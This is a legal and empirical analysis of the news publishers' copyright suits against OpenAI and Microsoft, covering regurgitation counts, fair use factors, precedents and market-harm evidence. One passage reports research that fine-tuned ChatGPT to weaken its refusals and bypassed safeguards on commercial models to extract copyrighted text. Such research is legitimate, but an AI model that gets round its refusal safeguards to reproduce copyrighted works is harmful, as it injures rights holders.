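One objection is that the filter may have hidden copying. The News Plaintiffs say it came out of Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, but what the company did with it after they sued is blacked out in the public version of their motion. If OpenAI introduced the filter during the litigation, earlier conversations should contain more copying. The 88 million older logs can be used to check this because they predate the filter. Even if the sample contributed only OpenAI's 24 cases to the total of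 68, the older logs would contain just 44, or one in 2 million conversations. That is a lower rate than in the sample, so the counts are not evidence that the filter hid much copying.

This comparison is limited because the experts may have counted matches differently and the older logs contain no live retrieval. OpenAI also described the largest set of older logs as unrepresentative when it opposed handing them over.

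The publishers also object that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen, mostly because it had deleted the originals. This probably affects the overall rate only modestly. If the missing 2 million conversations had contained regurgitation ten times as often as the rest, restoring them would raise the count from 24 to about 46, and the rate would still be below 0.00025%. The billions of conversations that OpenAI deleted outside the sample are harder to account for, because nobody can now check whether they resembled the ones that survive.

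Redactions may matter more, because news paragraphs contain many names. If OpenAI's software masked a name in the middle of a copied passage, a search for exact matches would find two short fragments or nothing, unless the expert allowed for the gap.

The count also leaves out close paraphrase, because all 24 cases are verbatim. The publishers' complaints also cover answers that closely summarize articles. A search for exact matches might miss a passage with one word in ten changed, although a reader would recognize it. In the authors' suits, OpenAI's expert counted near-verbatim passages as well and found 14 cases in the same 20 million conversations. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract exactly.

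OpenAI replies that Judge Stein has already rejected the claim that summarizing an article's facts infringes its copyright. It adds that anyone who thinks a particular answer is too similar to an article would have to prove infringement for that answer separately. This is a good response on ordinary summaries, but lightly altered copying can still infringe, and a count of verbatim cases does not measure how common such copying is. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI again stressed in its own October brief that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

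### What the experts could extract

In one of two tests on the models at issue, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 articles chosen at random from those in the suits. The models produced more than 68,000 outputs, none of which contained regurgitated text.

This result fits the evidence from the logs but adds less than the number of outputs suggests. Even if the true rate were one in 100,000 outputs, far higher than the rate in the logs, a test of this size would find nothing about half the time. ChatGPT may also have been unable to regurgitate many of the articles because they weren't in its training data. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data, PPC Land reported. If the 710 articles had the same mix, about 300 of them were not in the training data the experts identified.

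In the other test, OpenAI's expert tried to make the models reproduce articles. He chose 19 articles at random, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets, and used more than 9,400 prompts, or about 500 per article. On average he obtained 2.3% of an article's text. He could have reached that average by getting a phrase or two from every article, or by getting more than 40% of one article and nothing from the others. A random sample of 19 is also likely to miss the few articles that a model has memorized best, such as those that many websites have reposted.

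Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran the largest tests. They used more than 250 million prompts, versions of GPT that are not open to the public, and settings available only through OpenAI's service for software developers. OpenAI says they obtained partial text from less than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, on average, less than 4.4% of each of those works. It calls the attempts "extreme" and contrasts the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that researchers recovered in the Google Books case.

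OpenAI is right that these tests do not resemble ordinary use. No reader would send millions of prompts to a model the public cannot use just to read part of an old article. But the publishers also want to show that the models contain their work, and even unusual prompts can show this if the matching text was not already in the prompt and the passages are too long to be a coincidence.

With about 6 million articles from The Times alone, a share close to 2.6% would mean partial text from more than 150,000 articles. For a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words, just over the length that researchers accept as evidence of memorization. That figure is an average, so some articles must have yielded more. Exhibit J to The Times's complaint shows that GPT-4 could reproduce long stretches of certain articles.

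### Independent research

Outside researchers have also found that models memorize some articles more than others. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) compared articles from The Times's lawsuit with arbitrary articles and with new ones that the models could not have seen. The lawsuit articles showed the most memorization and the new ones the least, although one comparison found no difference beyond the margin of error. Larger models memorized more, especially of articles with many copies online, such as those in Exhibit J. These results support both The Times's claim that the models memorized its work and OpenAI's claim that the newspaper's examples are not typical.

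Cooper recounts another 2024 experiment, in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service for developers and then extracted pieces of Times articles from it. Fine-tuning weakened the model's training to refuse such requests. The model had already stored the extracted text during OpenAI's earlier training. The experiment did not show what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have received.

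More recent work has concentrated on books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only long passages that matched the book nearly word for word. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered:

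- 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
- 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3;
- 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude and refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The 4.0% therefore reflects where GPT-4.1 stopped, and the model may have stored much more of the book. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results.

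*Harry Potter* is also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorized in one of Meta's models. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. An ordinary local news report, with few copies online, is probably much harder to extract.

The study does not directly test the models in the publishers' suits, which run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Judge Stein has put claims about newer models, including GPT-4.1, on hold. But the results show that a commercial chatbot can store almost an entire book even though its safeguards normally prevent users from seeing it. A model may therefore have memorized a lot of text even if the logs show a low rate of copying.

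That possibility matters for The Times's argument that a model which has memorized an article is itself an unauthorized copy. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court accepted a similar argument in a case that the music rights organization GEMA brought against OpenAI, although the ruling was under appeal when they published their study. If an American court agreed, the publishers could use extraction tests to show that a model contained their articles.

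## Whether training on news articles is fair use

### The training data

OpenAI copied news articles to train its models, whether or not ChatGPT ever repeated them to a user. On September 4, 2026, the news plaintiffs asked Judge Stein to rule that this copying infringed their copyrights and was not fair use, and OpenAI asked him to rule that it was fair use.

Most of the articles came from the web. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI built WebText for GPT-2 and a larger version, WebText2, for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From GPT-3 onward it also used Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that the company filtered this archive and wanted a broad range of text, rather than news in particular, because it was building "generalist" models.

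The publishers say they never authorized Common Crawl to archive their work, and that Common Crawl's terms require users to respect the terms of the sites it copies. The archive also contains paywalled articles, because Common Crawl's crawler saves a page without running the code that checks for a subscription. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI answered in October that it had used the data subject to Common Crawl's policy on robots.txt, had applied a blocklist to exclude the publishers' websites, and had not bypassed any paywall. The paywall claim can be true even if OpenAI trained on paywalled articles, since a company can download an archive that already contains them without bypassing a paywall. The publishers' experts say the training data still contained millions of the publishers' articles.

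OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles, including nearly everything the newspaper published between January 1, 1987 and June 19, 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, distributed it under a license that allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus, but this denial covers only one kind of training for one model.

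Using the corpus in a commercial product would have broken the license, but that would not decide whether the use was fair, because fair use does not require permission. The Supreme Court has also doubted whether a copier's good or bad faith matters to fair use.

### Counting the copied articles

OpenAI says that the publishers' experts place only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million or so. The Times alone accounts for 6,030,928 articles, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the works.

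The publishers want summary judgment only on articles whose published text closely matches the companies' copy, and would leave the rest to a jury. For The Times and the Daily News group, an article qualifies if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share 16 consecutive words. The comparison ignores quotations and non-letter characters.

For example, the eight words in "The mayor hid the loan from the council" form six overlapping three-word sequences, starting with "the mayor hid" and "mayor hid the". If the copy has "concealed" instead of "hid", three of the six no longer match and the score falls to 50%. A rival reporter's own sentence, "Council members never learned about the borrowing," would score zero.

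A changed word matters much less in a whole article. An article of 500 words has 498 sequences, and 399 of them must match to reach 80%, so a copy could differ in 33 scattered words and still pass. A copy missing the last 90 words would also pass, at 82%, but one that stopped after two paragraphs would fail.

This test is good at separating copies from independent reports of the same facts. It ignores quotations, so two reports of one speech don't match merely because both quote the speaker. But newspapers reprint wire stories, and other websites repost newspaper articles, so a match shows that OpenAI had the text but not where it came from. Copying a repost can still infringe if the suing publisher owns the article, so the dispute over ownership matters.

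Ziff Davis compares single words instead of sequences. It counts a text as an exact copy if the text contains 95% of the article's words, and as a revised version if it contains 80% of them and the two texts share more than half of their combined vocabulary. The vocabulary requirement screens out long pages, which contain many of the words in almost any short article. For example, if a page with 2,000 different words contains 200 of an article's 250 different words, the two share only 200 of 2,050 words, or about 10%. The test ignores word order, so it is looser than The Times's, and two reviews of the same phone could come closer to passing it.

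### Whether training has a new purpose

On the first fair use factor, OpenAI says that the publishers wrote their articles to engage human readers, while it used them to extract language patterns and facts about the world. This produced a program that writes new text for more than a billion people. The publishers reply, according to PayAuthors' summary of their October brief, that training shares the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers.

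The answer depends partly on how broadly a court describes the use. Newspapers and chatbots both inform people, but that description is broad enough to cover an encyclopedia too, and under *Warhol* courts examine the specific use that the plaintiff challenges. A training copy helps to produce a model and does not inform anyone directly. People use the model to write code, plan meals and draft letters, and the publishers themselves estimated early on that no more than 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations involve their content.

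OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with live retrieval. ChatGPT gets current news from live retrieval rather than training, and this is OpenAI's best answer to the claim that training serves the same purpose as a newspaper. More than 95% of the Times articles in the suit were published before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds were published before 1981. Few people would ask a chatbot about a 1970 report on a city budget to follow the news, but the report's sentences are as useful as any others for teaching a model English.

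The figures on age describe only The Times's articles. Even 5% of six million is about 300,000, so the newspaper may be suing over many recent articles. Ziff Davis publishes product reviews and health advice that readers consult long after publication, and a model trained on such writing can answer the same questions without fetching anything.

OpenAI's statement that training extracts facts is also incomplete. A model learns by predicting the next word the author wrote, and the choice of words is the part of a news article that copyright protects. A list of facts would be much less useful for training. OpenAI replies that nobody owns language, grammar or style, and the Google Books decision allowed Google to copy protected text to provide information that copyright does not cover.

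Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, formally supports neither side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), but he agrees with OpenAI on the first factor, which he concludes strongly favors fair use. He dismisses the claim that models "absorb" the expressive value of their training texts as too vague to matter, and says courts should judge a model by its output under realistic conditions.

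The log evidence favors OpenAI on that standard. The publishers have a stronger argument about the articles that the models memorized, because a model that stores an author's sentences keeps the writing itself as well as the grammar. Their tests produced partial text from less than 2.6% of the works tested, so the argument would apply to only a small part of the archive unless a court assumed that the models had memorized many more articles than the tests found.

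OpenAI also cites Judge Stein's April 2025 ruling on summaries. MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Dismiss Copyright Suit By Newspapers Against OpenAI, Microsoft* notes that the ruling dismissed a claim in the Center for Investigative Reporting's suit. But a lawful summary does not prove that the copying used to produce it was lawful, as the *Ross* case discussed below illustrates.

### Whether OpenAI needed the articles

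The publishers' second argument on the first factor is that OpenAI and Microsoft had no especially good reason for copying, which *Warhol* requires when the copier's purpose closely resembles the original's. They say the companies' own experts admitted that the models did not need news content to generalize, meaning to handle text and tasks that were not in their training data.

2 Live Crew had to borrow from "Oh, Pretty Woman" to mock it, and Google had to scan a particular book to tell people what was in it. OpenAI did not need any particular article if, as the experts may have conceded, another text of similar quality would have taught the model nearly as much. Its blocklist also suggests that it could build models without the publishers' websites.

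A model could probably learn to generalize without news, but the same is true of almost any category of text, including cooking blogs and academic papers, and a developer that removed every such category would have nothing left to train on. In a California suit over song lyrics, Anthropic has argued that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web and that it collected lyrics only as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). A court that accepted this argument would ask whether developers needed a large and varied collection, and the answer would be yes.

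The publishers' argument also depends on how the court compares the purposes of training and reporting. Under *Warhol*, a use needs more justification the closer its purpose is to that of the original work. If Judge Stein finds that training has a very different purpose from reporting, he may not require OpenAI to show that it needed news in particular.

OpenAI justifies its copying by citing *Romanova v. Amilus*, in which the Second Circuit listed reasons for copying that courts had accepted. One was that the copier provided a valuable service to the public without giving people access to the copy. That describes training quite well, although in *Romanova* the court ruled against the copier, a website that had reprinted a photographer's picture.

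OpenAI adds that the publishers use its models themselves. The Times runs some of them through its ChatExplorer tool and has used them for advertising and branding campaigns, and the Daily News group also uses them. But a publisher can use a product without conceding that its maker built it lawfully, and a newspaper whose competitors all use AI has a reason to use it whatever it thinks of the training. Magistrate Judge Wang refused OpenAI's request for evidence about the newspaper's general use of AI, reasoning that fair use requires scrutiny of the defendant's conduct, as SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft's Fair Use Defense* reports. The evidence gives OpenAI some help on the question of purpose, because a newspaper that asks a model for advertising ideas is not using it as a substitute for a newspaper.

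### Facts and expression in news writing

Under the second factor, the nature of the work, fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work gets more than published work. OpenAI says the articles are published and "highly factual". It quotes a leading copyright treatise, Patry on Copyright, which says newspapers typically contain little expression. OpenAI's examples from the suit include a 1941 column of sports scores, TV listings from the 1976 Winter Olympics and a report of one day's snowfall in Colorado in October 2023.

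A table of snow totals may have almost no copyright protection, and the publishers weaken their case by including such items. But these items are little help in judging how much protection a 6,000-word investigation or a film review has. An archive of ten million works contains both kinds of material, and OpenAI has not shown how much of it consists of lists and scores. The Second Circuit has also rejected the idea that people may freely copy news reports because the reports are factual.

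Old articles can still be protected, because copyright in an American newspaper article from the mid-twentieth century can last for 95 years. The oldest Times articles in the suit, from 1928, entered the public domain on January 1, 2024, five days after the newspaper sued.

OpenAI probably wins the second factor for much of the archive, but that factor is unlikely to decide the case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California suit over books, the second factor favored the authors, but the judge still ruled in 2025 that training was fair use. In the first ruling in *Ross*, the AI developer lost even though the second factor favored it.

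### Copying whole articles

The publishers say that OpenAI copied entire articles, which ordinarily weighs against fair use under the third factor. OpenAI argues that copying whole articles was reasonable for training, and that the relevant measure is how much of the text reached the public.

Both parts of that argument have support in the Second Circuit. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the court allowed university libraries to keep complete scans of books for a search tool, because the tool would not have worked without them. The next year, it allowed Google to do the same. A language model's need for complete copies is less obvious, because it could learn a good deal from half of each article. OpenAI could answer that a model has to learn how the parts of a long text fit together, which requires complete examples. If the court accepts that training has a new purpose, it will probably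 accept whole copies too, as the judges did in *Bartz* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar California case.

OpenAI also relies on its comparison with the Google Books case, in which researchers recovered 16% of a book. The publishers' experts extracted 4.4% of an article on average.

The comparison favors OpenAI in two respects. Google's snippets were available to anyone, whereas some of the publishers' tests used versions of GPT that the public could not access. Also, 16% of a 100,000-word book is 16,000 words, far more than an ordinary news article contains.

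But 4.4% is an average, and the 16% was close to a maximum. If the experts extracted one article in 25 completely and 0.4% of each of the others, the average would still be about 4.4%, and a reader could get some articles in full. Google's permanent blocks prevented this for books. The researchers in the Google case also recovered mostly scattered fragments, whereas Exhibit J shows GPT-4 producing long continuous passages. To compare the two figures properly, a court would need to know how much text the experts extracted from the most heavily memorized articles and whether it was continuous.

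### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, wanted to build a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database. Ross asked for a license to train its AI on Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross then bought Bulk Memos, sets of legal questions and answers that a third party had drawn from Westlaw's headnotes. A headnote is a short summary of a legal point in a judge's opinion.

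In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case against Ross in the Delaware trial court, largely refused to decide it without a trial. The ABA Journal reported that he changed his mind on February 11, 2025, and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. No U.S. court had previously decided whether using copyrighted works as AI training data was fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

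The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Its decision was the first by a U.S. appeals court on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a "highly similar purpose".

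*Ross* is the publishers' best authority on training. Ross's tool answered users' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and did not display the headnotes. Ross lost anyway, so a developer cannot defend its training copies merely by showing that the public never saw them. The decision also helps the publishers show originality. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each headnote within 800 characters where possible. If a summary that short and closely tied to a judge's words can qualify for copyright, most news paragraphs can too.

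OpenAI says *Ross* is different, and it has a good argument about the purpose of its copying. Ross copied a legal database's summaries to build another legal research product, whereas OpenAI trained on the web at large to build a model with thousands of uses. The judges stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in pending suits almost immediately. A chatbot that answers questions about the news resembles Ross's product more closely than the underlying model does, so the publishers need the court to judge the chatbot and the model together.

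The ruling also has critics. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. This objection would matter most for short factual sentences such as sports results. The group filed a brief supporting the defendants in the OpenAI litigation (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

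A few months earlier, in April 2026, the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, an online service for building codes, had made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards, and it refused to block the service while the suit continued. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, notes that the precedent may be harder to apply to AI than the companies would like. The same court issued both decisions within six months, which suggests that the facts about purpose and competition will matter more than whether a case involves new technology.

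### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training large language models on books was highly transformative and, on the evidence before them, fair use.

In his ruling in *Bartz*, a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training to the way a person reads to learn to write. OpenAI quotes his opinion as calling this use "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". In the original sentence he was describing the technology, but the difference is small because he also called the use itself exceedingly transformative.

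Judge Alsup reached a different result on the pirated books. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which he considered fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, including books it might never use for training. He held that building this library was a separate use and was not fair, and he ordered a trial on it. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

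In *Kadrey*, a suit by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria saw "no serious question" that training served a further purpose and had a different character from the books. Meta had also used pirated copies, but he considered the downloads in light of the training they were for rather than as a separate use. The two judges therefore disagreed about acquisition, though they agreed about training. Meta won largely because the authors had produced little evidence of market harm, the fourth fair use factor.

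The split over acquisition could affect the news cases because the publishers seek judgment on both the gathering of articles and training. Under Judge Alsup's approach, OpenAI might have to justify each dataset separately, including any copies it kept but did not train on. Sag is closer to Judge Chhabria and would consider the source of the material only under the fourth factor. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, wants the knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against fair use.

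That argument is more useful to the authors suing OpenAI than to the newspapers. OpenAI took most of the news articles from pages the publishers had put on the open web. The nearest equivalents to a pirated library are the paywalled articles in Common Crawl and the Annotated Corpus, and neither is as bad for OpenAI as a collection of stolen books.

The Times also argues that the authors in the two California cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their work, and that Judge Stein should apply precedents from the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of those rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The evidence differs too. The authors in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had shown users copies of their books, and tests in *Kadrey* could not draw more than about 50 words from any one book, whereas the news plaintiffs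 have Exhibit J as evidence of copying in the models' output. These differences make it harder for OpenAI to treat training as separate from its products, though they do not undermine what the judges said about the purpose of training.

### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The next ruling on training may come from another California case. In March 2026, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they asked her to reject a fair use defense for both. Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics in the output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic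 asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The music publishers' case resembles the newspapers' suits more than *Bartz* does, because the publishers challenge both training and output, and a song lyric, like a news article, is short enough for a chatbot to repeat in full.

At the first of two hearings in October, Judge Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics was fair use and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use too (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At the second, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her difficulty was partly that a repeated lyric, a parody and an original song in a similar style raise different questions. Judge Stein faces the same problem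 with verbatim passages, close paraphrases and summaries of news.

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a California judge dismissed the music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed them to amend their complaint. Judge Lee had apparently not yet ruled on fair use for the 499 songs.

### The precedents that bind Judge Stein

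Judge Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, and neither has decided whether training an AI model is fair use. None of these AI decisions binds him, but he can adopt the reasoning of any that persuades him. The California rulings come from trial judges of his own rank. *Ross* carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court, though one in a different circuit.

Sag argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* applied a principle the Second Circuit had already used in *HathiTrust* and the Google Books case. Under that principle, technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and does not significantly harm the market. The Copyright Alliance replies that *Warhol* has seriously weakened the decisions the defendants rely on. That is hard to accept for the Google Books decision, because the Supreme Court cited it with approval in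 *Warhol* and the Second Circuit still endorsed its reasoning two years later in *Romanova*.

The publishers can also cite Second Circuit precedents, including *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco's scientists had photocopied whole journal articles for their files, and the court ruled against the company even though the articles were factual and the copies never left it. Internal copying of complete articles is therefore not automatically fair use. But the scientists copied the articles to read them, which is what the journals were for, and nobody at OpenAI read the training copies in that way.

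*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) concerned the copying of news broadcasts. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let paying clients search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found this somewhat transformative because it helped clients find material they would otherwise have missed. It still ruled for Fox, because TVEyes delivered nearly all the programming its clients wanted to see and took revenue that belonged to Fox. The court also gave no weight to the argument that the factual nature of news favored fair use.

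If Judge Stein considers the training copies alone, they look much more like Google's scans than TVEyes's clips, and OpenAI should win the first factor. The publishers have a better chance if he treats training as one step in building a service that answers questions about the news. They would still have to show that ChatGPT gives people the articles' expression and not just the facts, just as TVEyes gave its clients Fox's own footage along with the facts.

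## Whether chatbots harm the market for news

The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the copyrighted work. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft harm that market in three ways. Readers who get an answer from a chatbot may stop visiting news sites. Publishers lose license fees when AI developers take articles without permission. And cheap machine-written articles may crowd out real reporting, a theory known as market dilution.

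Under *Campbell*, a court considers the effect of the defendant's own copying and also what would happen if copying of the same kind became widespread, so a small effect from one chatbot would not decide the question of market harm.

### OpenAI's study of news readers

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to find out whether people visit the publishers' websites less once they start using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, he analyzed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits. He did not have enough individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) or The Intercept, so he examined their overall web traffic and found no effect there either.

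Data on individuals are much more useful than traffic totals. Visits to a news site rise and fall with elections, wars and changes to Google's search results, so a drop in total visits does not show its cause. With individual data, an economist can compare, over the same months, people who adopted ChatGPT with people who did not. The findings for CIR and The Intercept are weaker because they lack this comparison.

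The comparison can still mislead if people who adopt ChatGPT differ from those who don't. Suppose adopters were becoming more interested in news and would have gone from 10 visits a month to 12, but using ChatGPT reduced that by two. They would still make 10 visits, the same as people whose habits never changed, so the comparison would show no loss. A study of ChatGPT users also cannot detect a loss of visits that occurs among users and non-users alike. For example, websites full of machine-written articles could draw readers away from newspapers whether or not those readers had ever used ChatGPT.

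The publishers' experts criticized Goldfarb's analysis, but OpenAI says they produced no data showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. One of the experts described how traffic to The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis had changed since ChatGPT's release. OpenAI cites this as an admission, but the public version of its brief blacks out what the expert said about all three.

The publishers answer that they do not have to prove a loss, because the defendants must prove there was none. In *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*, Kint (2026) adds that growth in a company's total traffic cannot justify the use of each article. Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include The Times.

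Relying on the burden of proof is risky. Meta had the same burden in *Kadrey*, and it offered an expert's analysis showing no effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors had almost no evidence to rebut it, and they lost. If Judge Stein finds Goldfarb's study sound, criticism alone may not be enough to defeat it.

### Clicks from chatbots

The publishers' evidence includes Microsoft's data on click-through rates (the share of displayed links that people follow). PPC Land reports that these rates were lower for Copilot than for ordinary Bing searches, for websites belonging to The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. The figures are redacted in the public version of the publishers' brief, so the size of the drop is unclear.

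The publishers pair these figures with a remark by Microsoft's lead counsel, quoted in MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). The lawyer said chatbots have the advantage of being "actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning a list of links. The publishers take this to mean that chatbots divert readers from the sites that did the reporting.

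Copilot and Bing also handle different requests. Someone who asks Copilot to shorten an email has no reason to click on a newspaper, so counting such requests would lower Copilot's click-through rate even though no newspaper lost a reader. The useful comparison is between people who asked Copilot and people who asked Bing the same questions about the news. If Microsoft's records allow that comparison, they could be the case's best evidence of lost readers. Microsoft has submitted declarations from its own experts on economic and consumer issues, Catherine Tucker and On Amir.

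The publishers also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. According to those figures, Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site in 2015. By June 2025, the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI. Cloudflare's published data for mid-2025 showed a lower ratio for OpenAI, 1,091 to 1, and a dashboard the company opened in July 2026 showed ratios between 118 to 1 and nearly 50,000 to 1.

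These ratios show how little traffic publishers get in return for being crawled, but they do not measure lost readers. A company that collects millions of pages for training will have a high ratio even if nobody uses its chatbot for news. If OpenAI stopped collecting training data, its ratio would fall sharply even if newspapers gained no visitors.

### Independent studies of AI answers

Much of the independent research on lost clicks concerns Google, which puts AI-written summaries above its search results but is not a defendant. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of search, since Google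 shows summaries more often for questions that a paragraph can answer.

A randomized study avoids that problem by randomly choosing which users see the summaries. PPC Land cites one that found Google's summaries reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%.

Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman examined news sites more broadly in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) and found a moderate decline in traffic after August 2024. They also found that large publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers lost about 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors compared with those that did not. The publishers that blocked crawlers may have lost readers whom AI products would otherwise have sent them, though they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

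This research makes the publishers' account more plausible, because it shows that people click less when they get an answer on the page. It also complicates the case against OpenAI and Microsoft, because Google's summaries may have caused more of any search traffic loss a newspaper had in 2025 than ChatGPT did.

### Growth at The Times

OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances. The Times has more revenue and subscribers than ever. It passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and OpenAI says the Times is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. Its digital advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $114.0 million, up 20.7% from a year earlier.

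Growth alone does not show that The Times was unharmed, because a court has to compare its business with what it would have been without the copying. If The Times had a record 12.5 million subscribers but would have had 13 million without ChatGPT, it would have lost half a million. The Times also sells games, recipes and sports coverage, so its subscriptions could grow even if fewer people paid for its news. Still, a business growing this fast is unlikely to have suffered a very large loss, and the figures give OpenAI reasonable support on that point.

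The evidence from Ziff Davis is more mixed. Its revenue grew 3.5% in 2025, and its annual report for that year did not list generative AI as a material risk. But in August 2026 it cut the book value of its health sites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell. ChatGPT may have contributed, because chatbots are well suited to health questions, but so may Google's summaries, which answer the same questions. The annual report is also limited evidence, because a loss too small to matter to investors can still count in a copyright case.

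The public version of OpenAI's brief redacts most of the numbers for the other plaintiffs, including changes in the Daily News group's digital subscriptions, The Intercept's member contributions and CIR's finances after a 2024 merger. Local newspapers had been losing money for years before ChatGPT, so even a steep decline would not by itself show how much of the loss AI had caused.

### Why OpenAI says lost readers may not count

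OpenAI has a legal argument that would make most of this evidence irrelevant. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies demand for information. OpenAI answers that copyright does not protect information. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit held that copyright generally does not protect against sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact.

OpenAI also cites *NXIVM Corp. v. Ross Institute* (2004), in which the Second Circuit ruled on critics who had quoted from the manual of a self-improvement seminar. The court said the relevant effect was that of using the plaintiff's expression, not that of the defendant's work as a whole. If the critics' arguments persuaded people not to enroll, that loss did not count, because the persuasion did not come from the copied words.

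The distinction between reporting facts and copying wording can exclude most of a newspaper's lost readers from the fourth fair use factor. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot who won an election and then do not open a newspaper. If the chatbot answers without copying the newspaper's wording, OpenAI's position is that the newspaper has lost 100 readers but suffered no harm under that factor. If the chatbot copies the newspaper's analysis at length and 10 people read that instead of the article, those 10 lost readers may count as harm. The conversation logs show very little word-for-word copying, so the publishers would have trouble finding many readers lost this way.

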